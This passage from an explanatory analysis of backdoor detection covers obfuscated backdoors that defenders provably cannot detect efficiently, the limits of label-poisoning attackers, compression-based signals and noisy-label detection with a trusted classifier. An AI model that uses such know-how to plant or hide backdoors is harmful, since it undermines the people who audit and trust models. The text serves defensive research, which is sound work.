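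For general programs of moderate size, efficient defence is impossible under two cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, flips its answer on the trigger and obfuscates the code, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but no efficient algorithm can determine how it works. Even with the complete program and the trigger, the defender can't do noticeably better than guessing.

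As Kaneko points out, this attacker writes the function directly. An attacker who can only poison labels gets whatever function training finds, and training cannot find the obfuscated one. This particular obstacle therefore does not apply to poisoned datasets, but that does not prove that an efficient detector for them exists.

### Learnable rules and honest mistakes

A perfectly hidden backdoor in a real network requires both spare capacity and a rule that training can find. The results of Manoj and Blum and of Kaneko seem to disagree about the hard rule with 16 random weights, because memorisation capacity is supposed to be enough for a backdoor and the language models had room to memorise thousands of the rule's examples. But the learner in Manoj and Blum has unlimited computing power and finds a classifier that fits if one exists, so it could try all 2^160 keys.

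A working backdoor therefore makes poisoned labels easier to compress, at least in new data. Suppose a network with ten classes has learned the trigger in the invented dataset. When it predicts the attacker's class for a triggered image, it gives that class a probability of at least one tenth, so the label takes at most 3.32 bits, compared with 7.49 under the trusted baseline. Each new poisoned label would save more than 4 bits, however complicated the trigger's pixel pattern. But an attacker can stop adding examples once the network has learned the rule, so the training set may contain hardly any labels that offer this saving.

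For dirty-label attacks, a trusted classifier can also provide a rough substitute for the labels that Kaneko's defender receives. The defender marks every training image whose label differs from the classifier's answer. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, this marks nearly all of the 500 poisoned images, along with about 2,475 clean ones. Only 17% of the marked images are poisoned, but the marks may still be good enough to learn from. Kaneko cites a standard result that if a share η of the labels is wrong at random, a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. With 5% of the labels wrong, it needs only 23% more examples. The learner would still have to be more than 99% accurate to do better than always answering that there is no trigger.

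This is difficult because a classifier's mistakes are not random. Its predictions would also differ from the labels of the toy shop's photographs, and a learner trained on the marks could then find the logo as easily as the patch.
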